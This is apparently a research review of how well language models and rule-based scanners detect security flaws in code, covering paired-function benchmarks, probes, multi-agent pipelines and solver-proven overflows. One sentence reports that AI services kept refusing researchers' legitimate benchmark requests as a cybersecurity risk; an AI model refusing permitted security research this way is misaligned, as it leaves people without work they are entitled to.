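For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval around the net score includes zero. All 37 are open models, so this count mostly reflects smaller models rather than the strongest ones. Another 30 models, including all seven in the table, have net scores clearly above zero, between 3 and 22 points. The remaining model, an altered version of a Llama model, scores slightly but measurably below zero.

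The models do differ from the baseline in how often they give both versions of a function the same verdict. For 64 of the 68 models, this happened more often than independent judgements would produce. Opus 4.8, for example, flagged 63% of all functions. If it had judged each one independently, it would have flagged both versions in about 40% of pairs and cleared both in about 14%, but the actual shares were 53% and 27%. The paper concludes that verdicts depend on the text the two versions share. This is consistent with a model responding to the kind of function, such as one that parses an untrusted file, and seldom changing its verdict because of one added check.

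Model size and security tuning helped less than one might expect. The best open model, a modified Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters, had a net score of 21.9, level with Grok 4.3. Seven open models that their makers had tuned for security work, including VulnLLM-R's 7-billion-parameter model, scored between −3 and +4.

The method used to read the verdict does not explain the low scores either. Some studies extract the verdict with a simple program, while others ask another language model what the answer concluded. When three such models reread the answers, the median change in pair-correct was 0.1 points. One exception was an altered version of gpt-oss-20b, which opened with "vulnerable" for both versions of the code in 99% of pairs, although its explanations often concluded otherwise. Rereading raised its pair-correct from 0.6% to between 16% and 18%.

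The limit on answer length also made little difference. PrimeVul's released settings stop an answer after 1,024 tokens (word fragments), and at that limit GPT-5.2 failed to reach a verdict in 19% of its answers. Yet on the 90 pairs tested at both limits, raising the limit to 32,768 tokens added only about 2 points to pair-correct, within the margin of error. All the tests used the same prompt, so they did not measure the effect of its wording.

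Progress since 2024 is hard to see on PrimeVul. Opus 4.8 had a net score of 5 points, GPT-5.2 had 7, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-R1 had 14, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had −3. GPT-4 scored 4.6 two years earlier. The newer scores come from 200 pairs each and could be off by about five points in either direction. The prompts and pairs also differ from those used to test GPT-4. The 2026 studies count 435 test pairs in PrimeVul, while Ding and colleagues had 564.

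The order of the models is also uncertain. Averaged over all six sets, Grok 4.3 and Opus 4.8 tie at 11.4 points. Within each set, only 3 of 36 comparisons between models adjacent in the pair-correct ranking showed a clear difference. Four of the five public sets are older than every model tested, so the models may have seen the fixes in training. That would normally raise the scores, so it cannot explain why they are so low.

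### What the probe found in the models' activations

A low score might mean that the function's text contains too little information to judge it, or that the model picks up useful information that doesn't reach its answer. To look for the second possibility, Cichoń and Dmitruk examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations over each labelled function and used the results to train a probe, in this case a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products. They tested the probe only on projects it had not been trained on.

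The test was easier than giving a verdict because the probe only had to score the vulnerable version above its own fix, which would happen half the time by chance. In six open models, it ranked 81% to 82% of pairs correctly. The models' written verdicts scored 50% to 57% on the same scale, counting identical verdicts on both versions as half a success.

Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, which could disadvantage them in a comparison with a graded score. The paper also reports a graded score for the models' answers, based on how much probability each model gave to "yes" over "no" when asked whether the function contained a vulnerability. This score ranked only 45% to 55% of pairs correctly.

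Much of the probes' success could come from length. Fixes usually add code, so the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, and a rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable beats every probe. A further test therefore used 564 of the pooled pairs whose two versions differ in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier using only word and symbol frequencies. The activations therefore contain information beyond length and vocabulary.

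On the 125 pairs where the fix made the function shorter, however, the median fell to 55%, close to chance. The probe seems to have learned to recognize added security code. For instance, a bounds check just before a copy operation is good evidence that someone has fixed the function, but detecting that check doesn't require identifying the flaw.

A probe cannot prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. One could test this by altering the activations along the direction the probe learned and checking whether the model's verdict changes, but the study did not include this test. The probe also learned from labelled examples, which the models did not have. Ranking two versions of a function requires no threshold, whereas a reviewer of new code has to decide whether a single function is vulnerable without seeing the fixed version.

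The authors conclude that the low scores are not explained by a lack of usable information in the function's text. This is right in the narrow sense that the text contains clues the verdicts do not reflect. But where a function's safety depends on what its callers check, the probe could rank the pair correctly just because the fixed version looks like a fix. The authors accept that such pairs exist and that they did not measure how well people would do on them.

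### Multi-agent pipelines that report higher scores

Several groups report better results from pipelines in which multiple agents handle different steps of the review or argue about the verdict. VulTrial, an earlier pipeline, stages a mock trial with four GPT-4o agents and got 81 of the 435 PrimeVul pairs right, or 96 after training. Three studies from 2026 report higher scores, each giving the reviewer a different kind of help.

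The highest figure comes from *Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026), whose pipeline, Phoenix, got 275 of 427 pairs right. Cichoń and Dmitruk describe this result as 64% of the same 435 pairs, but eight of those were excluded because Phoenix's first agent produced malformed output.

Phoenix uses three agents in sequence. The first receives the vulnerable function, the fixed function, the CVE description and the developer's commit message, and cuts both functions down to the relevant code. The second uses the shortened functions, the CVE description and the commit message to write a "contract", a list of conditions that the fixed code meets and the vulnerable code breaks. The third judges each version separately against the contract. For one function from TensorFlow Lite, the contract required the function to return immediately if a certain size was zero, so the third agent only had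 to check whether it did.

Wang and Huang argue that this does not leak the answer because the third agent never sees the two versions together. They compare the second agent to an auditor who studies a patch to learn what the code should have done, and suggest that in practice the contracts could come from existing tests or security policies. The method could be useful for checking whether known fixes are in place. But a reviewer of new code has no fix to study, so the 64% does not measure the ability that PrimeVul's pairs normally test.

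Without the contract, the same pipeline got 85 pairs right, or 19.9%. Even then it had an advantage, because the first agent could see the fix when it trimmed the code.

*AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that does not use the fix. One agent marks suspicious lines in the function. A second traces the variables on those lines through the rest of the repository to give the reviewer context from outside the function. A third writes arguments for and against a vulnerability and gives a verdict, which a fourth can overrule if it finds a specific error in the reasoning.

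AEGIS got 122 of the 435 pairs right and reversed 63, for a net score of 59 pairs, or 13.6 percentage points. The 122 comes from following up two suspicious lines per function, the best of ten settings the team tried on the test pairs. Following up three lines gave 112 correct pairs, and ten lines gave 93. Choosing the setting on the test pairs makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new code.

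The fourth agent overruled 186 verdicts, 105 of them correctly. Many of its mistakes involved flaws where a check was missing. The evidence it received listed what the code contained, and the agent tended to dismiss arguments that something was missing as speculation. Even so, the pipeline got 28 more pairs right with this agent than without it.

By net score, AEGIS does no better than ReVD, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, but the nine-pair difference is too small to rank the two. ReVD got only 78 pairs right but reversed just ten, for a net score of 68. Fang and colleagues attribute this score partly to ReVD flagging most functions, which limits the number of reversed pairs. But a high flag rate limits correct pairs equally, as the formulas for the baseline show, so it cannot raise the net score by itself.

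*Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result without access to the fix. Its pipeline, ReasonVul, has three agents: one checks the function against rules from a secure-coding standard, one compares it with a similar past vulnerability and its fix, and one looks for ways an attacker might exploit it. If the agents disagree, they debate for up to two rounds, and if they still disagree, the pipeline answers "safe". ReasonVul uses Phi-4, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, none of which are recent.

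ReasonVul got 40% of the 435 pairs right. Its published recall of 79.77% and false positive rate of 40.23% imply a net score of 39.5 points, with only two pairs reversed. That is far above any single model in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, and there are several reasons to wait for an independent replication:

- On PrimeVul's validation set, the same two-round setting got only 30.42% of pairs right, a large gap for two samples from one dataset.
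- The team checked its rule for unresolved debates on the test set, where it added about 4 points compared with a majority vote.
- One agent alone, running on DeepSeek-V3 with no retrieved material, got 27.81% of pairs right with a net score of 24. Wang and Huang list a published result for DeepSeek-V3 of 67 pairs out of 435, whose precision and recall imply a net score of about 1.

The last point suggests that the gain began before any debate, perhaps because the prompt makes the agent propose attacks and then criticise them. If a better prompt can improve results that much, testing models with only one prompt may underestimate what they can do.

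Peng and colleagues' figure for majority voting does not fit the accuracies they report for the individual agents. They report that the agents first disagreed on 542 functions, that debate settled 389 of these correctly, and that a majority vote would have settled only 49 correctly. But when three agents split on a yes-or-no question, either one or two of them are right, so their individual accuracies determine how often the majority is right. The published accuracies imply that a majority vote would have settled about 330 of the 542 correctly, so debate still does better, but by a much smaller margin.

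The table puts these results beside single models on PrimeVul pairs. Some net scores are calculated from published precision and recall.

| Reviewer | Pairs | Pair-correct | Net score | Help beyond the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 9% | 5 | none |
| Grok 4.3 | 200 | 18% | 14 | none |
| VulTrial, untrained | 435 | 18.6% | 7 | none |
| ReVD | 435 | 17.9% | 16 | training on the task |
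| AEGIS | 435 | 28.0% | 14 | code from the repository |
| ReasonVul | 435 | 40.0% | 40 | coding rules and a similar past fix |
| Phoenix, no contract | 427 | 19.9% | 15 | code trimmed using the fix |
| Phoenix | 427 | 64.4% | 63 | a contract written from the fix |

No reviewer that sees only the function can get every pair right, because each label refers to only one CVE. Wang and Huang found two nearly identical copies of a function from the mruby project in the test pairs. One is labelled safe because it fixes one CVE, and the other is labelled vulnerable because it still contains another. A reviewer that gives both copies the same verdict must be wrong about one of them. Wang and Huang also read 97 fixed functions that Phoenix had flagged and judged that 17 had a real security problem. One of these, from QEMU, contains a developer's note that the code still needs to detect a buffer that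 is too short.

### Recent models on functions without a partner

Models score much higher when the vulnerable and safe functions are not versions of each other. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models 150 functions in C, Java and Python from VulnLLM-R's test data. The published rates imply that 78 were vulnerable and 72 safe. A model got credit for finding a vulnerability only if it also named the right CWE.

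| Reviewer | Recall | False positive rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 84.6% | 9.7% | 75 |
| Codex 5.3 | 82.1% | 15.3% | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | 27.8% | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 36.1% | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 43.1% | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 45.8% | 44 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 74.4% | 33.3% | 41 |

The last column is recall minus the false positive rate, which equals the net score on pairs. The frontier models reach 41 to 67 points on this measure, while no single model in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study scored above 22 on the pooled pairs. One likely reason is that unrelated functions differ in many ways besides the flaw, and a model can use any of those differences to tell them apart.

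Programming language seems to be another reason. On the C functions, four of the six frontier models found at least 95% of the vulnerabilities, but at most 58% of their alarms were correct. If half the C functions were vulnerable, those models flagged vulnerable functions at most 28 percentage points more often than non-vulnerable ones, close to Grok 4.3's result on C and C++ pairs. Java and Python must then have raised the average. That is mildly encouraging for reviewers of web code, but the sample is small, with 150 functions split across three languages, or about 50 each.

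The top reviewer in the table belongs to the authors' company, and the paper argues for specialised security models like it. It raised false alarms on only four fewer functions than Codex 5.3 (7 against 11). The paper's F1 figures also need careful reading, because they match an average over the vulnerable and safe classes, whereas F1 normally covers only the vulnerable class.

Dahiya and colleagues also tried to test Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos, but couldn't because the services kept refusing their requests as a potential cybersecurity risk. None of these five studies includes GPT-5.6, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.

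## How accuracy changes with the amount of code the reviewer sees

Most of the tests above gave the reviewer one complete function. A reviewer of code completions often sees less than that, and a reviewer of pull requests can see more. If models do badly on single functions because the evidence is elsewhere in the program, their scores should rise when they see more of the code.

### Unfinished code

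Code that looks dangerous halfway through a function may be fine once the function is complete. In the Flask example, the line after the call to `join` may check the path, but a reviewer that sees only the code up to that call has no evidence either way.

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, trained a classifier that splits code at blank lines into blocks, which the paper calls steps, and scores each step using only that step and the code before it. The labels come mainly from pairs of vulnerable and fixed versions of the same code. A step in the vulnerable version is labeled vulnerable if the fix changed it, and every step in the fixed version is labeled safe. This rule works better for flaws in existing lines than for missing checks, because a fix that only inserts a new block may leave no step in the vulnerable version to label as vulnerable.

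The team compared the 7-billion-parameter classifier with prompted open models of up to 120 billion parameters, but not with any closed frontier model. The table gives the results for single steps, and its last column is calculated from the share of vulnerable steps.

| Test set | Vulnerable steps | SecCodePRM's F1 | Best prompted model's F1 | SecCodePRM's accuracy | Accuracy of clearing every step |
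|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 50.2% | 25.5% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| PrimeVul pairs | 5.7% | 55.7% | 21.4% | 92.6% | 94.3% |
| PreciseBugs | 1.8% | 90.0% | 16.9% | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| ReposVul | 0.3% | 23.8% | 0.5% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Half of the examples in the first three sets are vulnerable. But most steps in a vulnerable example are harmless, so a reviewer that judges one step at a time still sees far more harmless steps than vulnerable ones. ReposVul is also unbalanced by example, with about one vulnerable example for every twelve safe ones. SecCodePRM has its highest accuracy and its lowest F1 on ReposVul. The published figures imply that it found about 36% of the vulnerable steps there and that about 18% of its alarms were correct. The imbalance may not be the only cause of these results, because ReposVul's vulnerable examples are also about 18 times as long as SVEN's.

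The PreciseBugs result is hard to believe. An F1 of 90% with an accuracy of 93.9% is possible only if at least 27% of the steps are vulnerable, and the paper reports that fewer than 2% are. The paper's text also gives this F1 as 100%, and the same classifier had an F1 of only 59% on complete PreciseBugs examples.

The comparison with prompted models has a similar problem, because the team apparently did not score SecCodePRM and gpt-oss-120b on the same steps or in the same way. The published SVEN scores imply that about 6% of the steps were vulnerable in the SecCodePRM test, but about 44% in the test of gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting. Recall does not depend on the share of vulnerable steps. SecCodePRM caught 56% of them and gpt-oss-120b caught 16%, with false positive rates of roughly 4% and 5%. Training a model for the task therefore probably helps, but the size of the advantage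 is uncertain.

On complete functions, Yu and colleagues report that SecCodePRM got 93.66% of PrimeVul pairs right and reversed none, far above any reviewer in the previous section. But they list 7,305 training pairs and 854 test pairs, while the original PrimeVul has 5,480 pairs in total, so this is not the standard split. The result needs to be replicated on the standard pairs before anyone relies on it. On complete SVEN functions, the classifier's accuracy was 72%.

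### Functions that are vulnerable only through their callers

Even a finished function often lacks the information a reviewer needs to tell whether it is vulnerable. In the audit of older datasets mentioned earlier, two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions and confirmed 151 as vulnerable (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024, *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*). They judged that a reader could not have recognised any of these flaws from the function alone.

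One example is a function from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, that divides a size by a number called `num_splits`. The caller supplies this number, and the program crashes if it is zero. The program is vulnerable only if some caller can pass zero.

In each dataset, 40% to 47% of the confirmed flaws depended on an argument in this way. Another 43% to 52% depended on a function the code calls. For instance, a Wi-Fi driver copied data it received from a search function defined elsewhere, and only that function's code shows how long the data can be. The remaining flaws depended on global variables, type definitions or the system running the program.

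The same doubt applies to functions labelled safe, which would often be vulnerable if other code called them differently. Risse and colleagues conclude that more than 90% of the functions in these datasets, whatever their label, cannot be judged without more context. To find out how classifiers had still scored well, they trained a simple one on word counts, ignoring word order. It scored about as well as the best published classifiers, so those may have relied largely on vocabulary.

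Their standard is strict, though, because a reviewer can make a good guess without being certain. For example, dividing by an unchecked argument is suspicious whoever calls the function. Guessing works particularly well on pairs where the fix adds a check inside the function. The probes described earlier seem to have used the presence or absence of such a check as a clue. A reviewer that relied on this clue would raise many false alarms in real projects, where callers often do the checking, but a test on such pairs would not penalise it.

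A function's code alone may not show that it is vulnerable. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PrimeVul pair from the database MariaDB. The vulnerable function contains only `return true`, which indicates to the query optimiser that a value is constant. The fixed version returns true only if the value depends on no tables. Neither version looks dangerous, because the crash comes from how the optimiser uses the result.

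### Adding callers and callees

Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, built the JitVul dataset to test whether surrounding code helps. It takes 879 CVEs from PrimeVul and links both versions of each function to the state of the repository at the time. They tested GPT-4o in three setups. In the first, the model saw only the function. In the second, it also saw up to five callers (functions that call it) and callees (functions it calls), chosen because their text resembled the function's. In the third, the model worked as an agent that could look up callers, callees and definitions itself.

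| What GPT-4o received | F1, plain prompt | Pair-correct, plain prompt | Pair-correct, step by step | Pair-correct, step by step with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 65.96% | 1.02% | 15.02% | 17.63% |
| Function and five callers or callees | 63.30% | 1.03% | 18.66% | 18.79% |
| Function and lookup tools | 57.77% | 17.63% | 19.13% | 18.89% |

Given a plain prompt and only the function, GPT-4o had an F1 of 65.96%, about what a reviewer would get by flagging everything, and it got only 1% of pairs right. Adding callers and callees made no difference. The agent, which could explore the code, got 17.63% of pairs right, which seems to be strong evidence for letting a reviewer do so.

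But telling the model to work step by step had almost the same effect without any extra code. The agent's format makes it write down a thought before each action, so it reasons in steps regardless of the rest of the prompt. Among setups that reason in steps, the extra code added about 4 points, or about 1 point when the prompt also included solved examples. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gained more from the tools. With the step-by-step instruction, its pair-correct score rose from 3.36% when it saw only the function to 16.81% when it ran as an agent.

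Part of these gains may come from a lower flag rate, which can raise pair-correct without any skill, as the baseline formulas showed. The agents labelled both versions vulnerable in about 35% to 50% of pairs, compared with up to 95% for models without tools. Yildiz and colleagues report precision of around 50% for every method, and on a balanced set, precision of exactly 50% means a net score of zero. Because the reported figure is rounded, the net score could be a few points, but a large improvement is unlikely.

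The team also read the models' explanations and found that, after a fix, the models often speculated about the newly added check and reported problems that did not exist. They did not establish how many of the flaws involve more than one function, so extra code may not have been useful for some pairs.

Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of context affects accuracy. They first fine-tuned two older classifiers, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on three datasets, with and without raw callers, callees and global variables. The raw context lowered accuracy in all six comparisons. On PrimeVul, for example, UniXcoder fell from 56.65% to 54.22%. The setup limited how much the context could help, because the function and its added context had to fit into 1,024 tokens.

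GPT-4.1 then summarised what each caller, callee or global variable meant for security, such as whether a caller passes on unchecked user input, and ranked them by relevance. The two classifiers received only the top-ranked items, but all six results were again lower than with the function alone. UniXcoder reached 55.26% on PrimeVul.

Accuracy rose only when the team also trained a model to reason about the code. GPT-4.1 used the fix and the CVE description to write explanations for the training examples, and the team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The full system, CPRVul, receives only the function and the selected context when it reviews code. It reached 67.78% accuracy on PrimeVul. That is a net score of about 36 points (twice the accuracy minus 100, on a balanced set), compared with 13 for UniXcoder and 4 for GPT-4.1 reading the function alone.

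CPRVul's accuracy on PrimeVul fell by about 15 points without the reasoning step and by about 2 points without the context selection. The paper is unclear on whether the version without selection received raw context or none, so the 2-point drop could reflect either the benefit of context as a whole or only the benefit of selecting it.

The difference in accuracy from UniXcoder varied by type of flaw. For permissions and access control, where the check that determines whether code is safe is often in a calling function, accuracy on PrimeVul rose from 52% to 79%. That result comes from only 48 functions and includes the effect of the reasoning training. For double frees, where a program releases the same memory twice, accuracy on another dataset fell by 7 points.

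### Asking what the developer assumed

If a function's text cannot settle whether it is vulnerable, a reviewer can instead report the conditions under which it would be. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, take this approach with an auditor called Creed. Böhme also co-wrote *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. Creed uses one prompt that leads the model through four steps, shown here for a sign-in function from a project called PolarLearn:

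1. **Action:** the model describes what the code does. The function returns the same error for an unknown email address and for a wrong password.
2. **Belief:** it infers what the developer assumed, in this case that an attacker cannot tell the two situations apart.
3. **Sanity check:** it judges whether the assumption is reasonable. Returning one error for both is standard practice.
4. **Violation check:** it works out when the assumption would fail. The function hashes the password only if the account exists, which takes time, so an attacker who measures the delay can learn which addresses have accounts.

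An assumption can also fail the third step. In PublicCMS, a function cancels any payment that belongs to the user's site, but sharing a site should not be enough to authorise the cancellation. This resembles the missing ownership check in the Flask example.

Liu and Böhme tested Creed on 50 CVEs published between September 2025 and March 2026. They chose CVEs newer than the training data of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in all the methods below. The functions are in ten programming languages and only ten of the flaws are memory errors, so the test is closer to a code assistant's typical output than PrimeVul is. They used GPT-5.4 to check whether each finding explained the known flaw, then reviewed every match it accepted. Each method received only the function.

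| Method | Known flaws explained, of 50 | Pairs right, of 50 | Findings to read per known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creed | 39 | 33 | 7.9 |
| Security-expert prompt with extended thinking | 34 | 26 | 11.3 |
| Step-by-step prompt adapted from PrimeVul | 27 | 27 | 5.2 |
| VulTrial | 21 | 20 | 3.3 |

Creed explained the most flaws, but its lead of five over extended thinking is small for a sample of 50. If a programmer reads only the first finding for each function, extended thinking does better, with 27 known flaws to Creed's 23. If the programmer reads two findings per function, Creed leads 34 to 29.

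The pair results are not comparable with those in the previous section. Here a reviewer gets a pair right if it explains the known flaw in the old version and does not report that flaw in the fixed one, whatever else it reports. Creed produced about six findings per vulnerable function, so a test that required a single verdict might well count it as flagging nearly everything.

The study also included a manual check of the first finding that Creed reported for each function. Of these 50 findings, 37 were real, including 14 flaws other than the one in the CVE. Missing context explains ten of the 13 false alarms, in which Creed described the dangerous condition correctly but a caller or a called function already prevented it. In the other three, Creed overlooked a safeguard inside the function.

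The test was easier than real use in one respect, because it included only functions that contain the root cause of the flaw. The researchers sampled 60 functions and discarded ten whose flaw had its cause elsewhere. Seeing more code would not have prevented every miss. One missed flaw broke an application's own rule that users who cannot download a file must not share it, and the researchers count such rules as knowledge that the code does not contain.

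### A whole file against a single function

More code can supply missing evidence, but it also gives the reviewer more places to look. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), which reports a small test, recommends filtering the code with a deterministic tool before a model reads it. Semgrep sells a scanner, so it has a commercial interest in that recommendation. It took two flaws that Anthropic had described when it presented its Mythos model, one in the OpenBSD operating system's network code and one in FreeBSD's file-sharing code. It gave five other models either the whole file or just the function containing the flaw, and ran each combination eight times.

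The models did much better on single functions than on whole files. Claude Opus 4.6 named the right flaw as its main finding in none of its 16 runs on whole files and all 16 on single functions. GPT-5.4 went from 2 runs to 16. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 8, all on the FreeBSD flaw, and missed the OpenBSD flaw in both conditions. These counts include runs with incomplete explanations, and no run on the FreeBSD function described the full overflow.

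Isolating the flawed function already reveals where the flaw is. A programmer who does not know this would have to submit every function in the file and read all the alarms. Semgrep tested no safe functions, so its results do not show how many alarms this method would produce.

The whole-file runs suggest that extra code distracts models. In seven of eight runs on the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 reported a different bug first and came to the right function only later. The trial covered only two flaws, too few to establish how common this is, but it shows that more code does not always help.

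### How much missing context explains

Missing context explains only part of the low scores on function pairs. When reviewers already reasoned in steps, the extra code in JitVul raised GPT-4o's pair-correct score by 1 to 4 points, and selecting context added about 2 points of accuracy in CPRVul. Changing how the model reasoned had a much larger effect in both studies. Both used older models and chose context in fairly crude ways, so a current agent might gain more from the same repository.

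The most common failure in the pair tests on recent models was flagging both the vulnerable and the fixed version of a function. When the fix adds a check inside the function, the reviewer can see that check, so not knowing the callers doesn't explain the mistake well. Missing context better explains failures on pairs like MariaDB's, and false alarms on ordinary code whose callers have already checked the input. Nobody has counted how many PrimeVul pairs are of each kind.

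## Model reviewers and rule-based scanners compared on generated and poisoned code

On generated code, a model reviewer finds flaws that a rule-based scanner misses. In a test on 100 snippets that people had labelled vulnerable or safe, a model judge found at least 26 of the 41 flaws that the scanner Bandit missed, though it also raised 11 false alarms, compared with Bandit's three. Another study reports a much wider gap between models and scanners, but its test included no safe code, so part of that gap may come from reviewers that flag nearly everything.

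### Scanner errors on generated code

Firouzi and Ghafari ran CodeQL and Semgrep on the 1,080 GPT-4o samples that their reviewers had labelled by hand. The last column below can be calculated from the other two and the share of vulnerable samples.

| Tool | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | about 11% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | about 32% |
| Both tools agree | 30% | 76% | about 6% |

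The paper reports that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's matched the human labels. These figures do not match the table, which implies about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL. Agreement is also a poor measure here because a tool that never flagged anything would match 61% of the labels.

Recall minus the false positive rate is more informative, and it is about 22 percentage points for Semgrep and 23 for CodeQL. The two scanners therefore separate vulnerable code from safe code about equally well, and Semgrep finds more flaws mainly because it flags twice as many samples. Both also reported many weaknesses of types other than the one each task was meant to provoke, and nobody checked whether those findings were correct.

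Adding a second scanner helps little. Semgrep and CodeQL together found about 58% of the flaws, only four points more than Semgrep alone, because Semgrep caught nearly nine in ten of the flaws that CodeQL found. A team would want a model reviewer to catch the 42% that both missed, but the study did not score one.

Both scanners and the generator's own check missed one flaw in the collection. The function is meant to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com, so it first tests the address against a pattern. An address that begins with `example.com@evil.com` may pass the test, but browsers treat the part before the `@` as a user name and go to evil.com. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure after criticising its own draft. When the researchers mentioned "open redirect risks" in the prompt, GPT-4o found and fixed the problem.

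Scanners also disagree with each other. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) tested C and C++ code from ten models. CodeQL found 37 types of weakness in the code, and another scanner, Snyk Code, found 10. With the models set up as secure coding assistants, CodeQL's count fell to 29 but Snyk Code's rose to 12, so whether the setup seemed to help depended on the scanner. These are counts of weakness types, so they do not show which scanner was right.

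Gaps in the scanners' rules have led some researchers to use a model judge instead. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) ran CodeQL on Python code from seven assistants and found no instances of six of the 12 weakness types they were looking for. The six included SQL injection and missing authentication, and CodeQL had no queries for three of them. The team then gave each snippet to GPT-4o and asked it to report any of the six types it could identify with high confidence.

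GPT-4o was also one of the seven generators, so it judged some of its own code. A count of zero from CodeQL does not prove that it missed flaws, because the code may not have contained them even where GPT-4o reported them. A fair comparison requires labels that come from neither tool.

### "Broken by Default": flaws that a solver found

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) took their labels from a mathematical solver. They gave seven models 500 prompts each that resembled ordinary programming tasks, which produced 3,500 files. Their analysis pipeline, COBALT, first searches each file for suspicious patterns. It then turns the condition for a flaw into a formula and passes it to the solver, Z3, which checks whether any values satisfy the formula and gives an example if they exist.

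COBALT reported a vulnerability in 55.8% of the files. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Z3 produced an example for 1,055 of the findings, and the rest are pattern matches without a proof. The rate of flawed answers was highest for prompts about integer arithmetic (87%) and lowest for prompts about cryptography (25%).

The paper's main example is a line of C that appeared in code from all seven models:

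```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves memory for `n` integers of four bytes each. A 32-bit number can hold at most 4,294,967,295, and a larger result wraps round and starts again from zero. If `n` is $2^{30}+1$, then

$$4 \times (2^{30}+1) = 2^{32}+4 \equiv 4 \pmod{2^{32}}$$

The program therefore reserves four bytes, enough for one integer, and then writes more than a billion integers there. The extra integers overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. A safe version first checks that `n` is no larger than the maximum size divided by four.

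Blain and Noiseux compared COBALT with scanners on an earlier, smaller collection of 250 files, which five models had written from 50 prompts. Z3 had proved a flaw in 90 of these files, 68 in C and 22 in Python. CodeQL flagged none of the 90. The other five scanners together flagged two, but only for using `strcat`, a risky C function for joining text, and not for the overflow itself.

The paper attributes this failure to how the tools work. Pattern rules do no arithmetic, and CodeQL's overflow queries look for a path from outside input to the calculation. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged only 7.6% of all the files, though the abstract gives that figure for six tools combined.

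For the self-review test, the researchers gave each model the flawed files it had written and asked it to review them for security vulnerabilities. One request timed out, which left 89 files.

| Model reviewing its own code | Files it identified as vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 | 68% |
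| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| All five | 70 of 89 | 79% |

Adding security instructions to the same 50 prompts helped much less, reducing the share of vulnerable files only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The researchers conclude that the models have learned about these flaws but do not apply that knowledge when generating code. If they are right, a separate review step is worthwhile even when the same model writes and reviews the code.

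### Why 70 of 89 is weak evidence of skill

Because the review set contained no safe code, a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 100%, as Mistral Large did. In the paired tests described earlier, GPT-5.2 flagged 84% of functions that developers had already repaired, so a reviewer with very little skill could flag 79% of flawed files. The paper also does not state that a reviewer had to name the flaw Z3 had proved. A complaint about something else in the same file may have counted as a success.

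A model given an open-ended request for problems can return a long list regardless of the code's quality. For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, review nine scripts, three each from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. They asked it for common security vulnerabilities and set a limit of five. It returned 45 findings, the maximum of five for every script.

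Nobody confirmed the findings by hand, and some, such as unused code, are hardly vulnerabilities. The paper concludes that every script was exploitable and that no generator was safer than the others. But a reviewer that always reports its full quota of findings would report 15 for each generator's three scripts, so it could not have revealed a safer generator.

In Blain and Noiseux's files, Z3 could assign any value to `n`, so it proved that the multiplication can wrap around, but not that an attacker can supply a value that causes this. A caller might never ask for more than a thousand integers. Risse and colleagues found the same difficulty with functions judged in isolation.

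The formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On a 64-bit computer, C normally does this multiplication in 64 bits, and if `n` is an ordinary 32-bit `int`, the result cannot wrap round to a small size. Whether a file is vulnerable depends on how it declares `n` and where it runs, so some of the scanners' misses may be correct verdicts and some of the models' hits may be false alarms. The 22 Python files are harder still to interpret, because Python's integers do not overflow and overflow is the only check the paper works through.

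Runtime tests address part of this objection. Blain and Noiseux built test programs for seven of the flaws, and six of the attacks worked. Four caused memory errors in C, one recovered a password from a weak hash, and one extracted a database through SQL injection. Python blocked the seventh attack. The C tests used the values Z3 had found, so they show what happens when a program receives a bad value, but not how often it can receive one.

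The choice of files also favours COBALT. All 90 were included because COBALT found flaws in them, so the comparison doesn't count anything else a scanner finds. The published counts imply that Semgrep and Bandit flagged eight files in which COBALT found nothing, and those could be false alarms or flaws that COBALT missed. Blain and Noiseux also have an interest in the result, since they founded the company Cobalt AI and their paper recommends making formal verification mandatory for security-critical code.

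The scanner result is better supported than the self-review result, but it is narrow. The paper's discussion of the proven flaws is almost entirely about integer overflows in size calculations. CodeQL and Semgrep have rules for path traversal and SQL injection, so it would be surprising if they missed nearly all flaws of those kinds.

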